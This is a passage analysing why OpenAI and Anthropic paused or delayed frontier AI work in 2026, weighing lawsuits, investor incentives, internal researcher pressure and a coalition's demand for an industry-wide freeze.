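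Fear of being sued may have made OpenAI more cautious. Florida sued the company in June over the safety of ChatGPT, especially for children, as Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) recounts. But eight more states did not sue until October, and California did not sue over the July attack until November 16, so those cases cannot have prompted either pause. Public pressure could have influenced how much OpenAI disclosed about the September pause, or how strictly it rewrote its rules afterwards. OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

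Anthropic's delay is harder to explain because, according to Dario Amodei, no incident prompted it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it had better filters against misuse.

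Investors probably did not cause the delay. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public on November 19, and people who had just bought into a fast-growing company had more reason to fear a delay than to ask for one. The midterms were over by then, and no law required the delay.

The simplest explanation is that the company acted on its own judgment about safety, which fits Amodei's earlier essay about pacing AI development. He published the essay four days after Coxon resigned, so the uproar may have influenced its content or timing. If so, the pressure came at least partly from inside Anthropic, where several senior researchers had publicly agreed with Coxon. Amodei needs those researchers, so he has reason to listen to them even without outside protests.

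The delay was also small compared with what the coalition wanted. The AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, and its competitors continued their work. The freeze Irreplaceable demanded would have to cover every leading company at once and last until someone outside those companies decided it was safe to continue.
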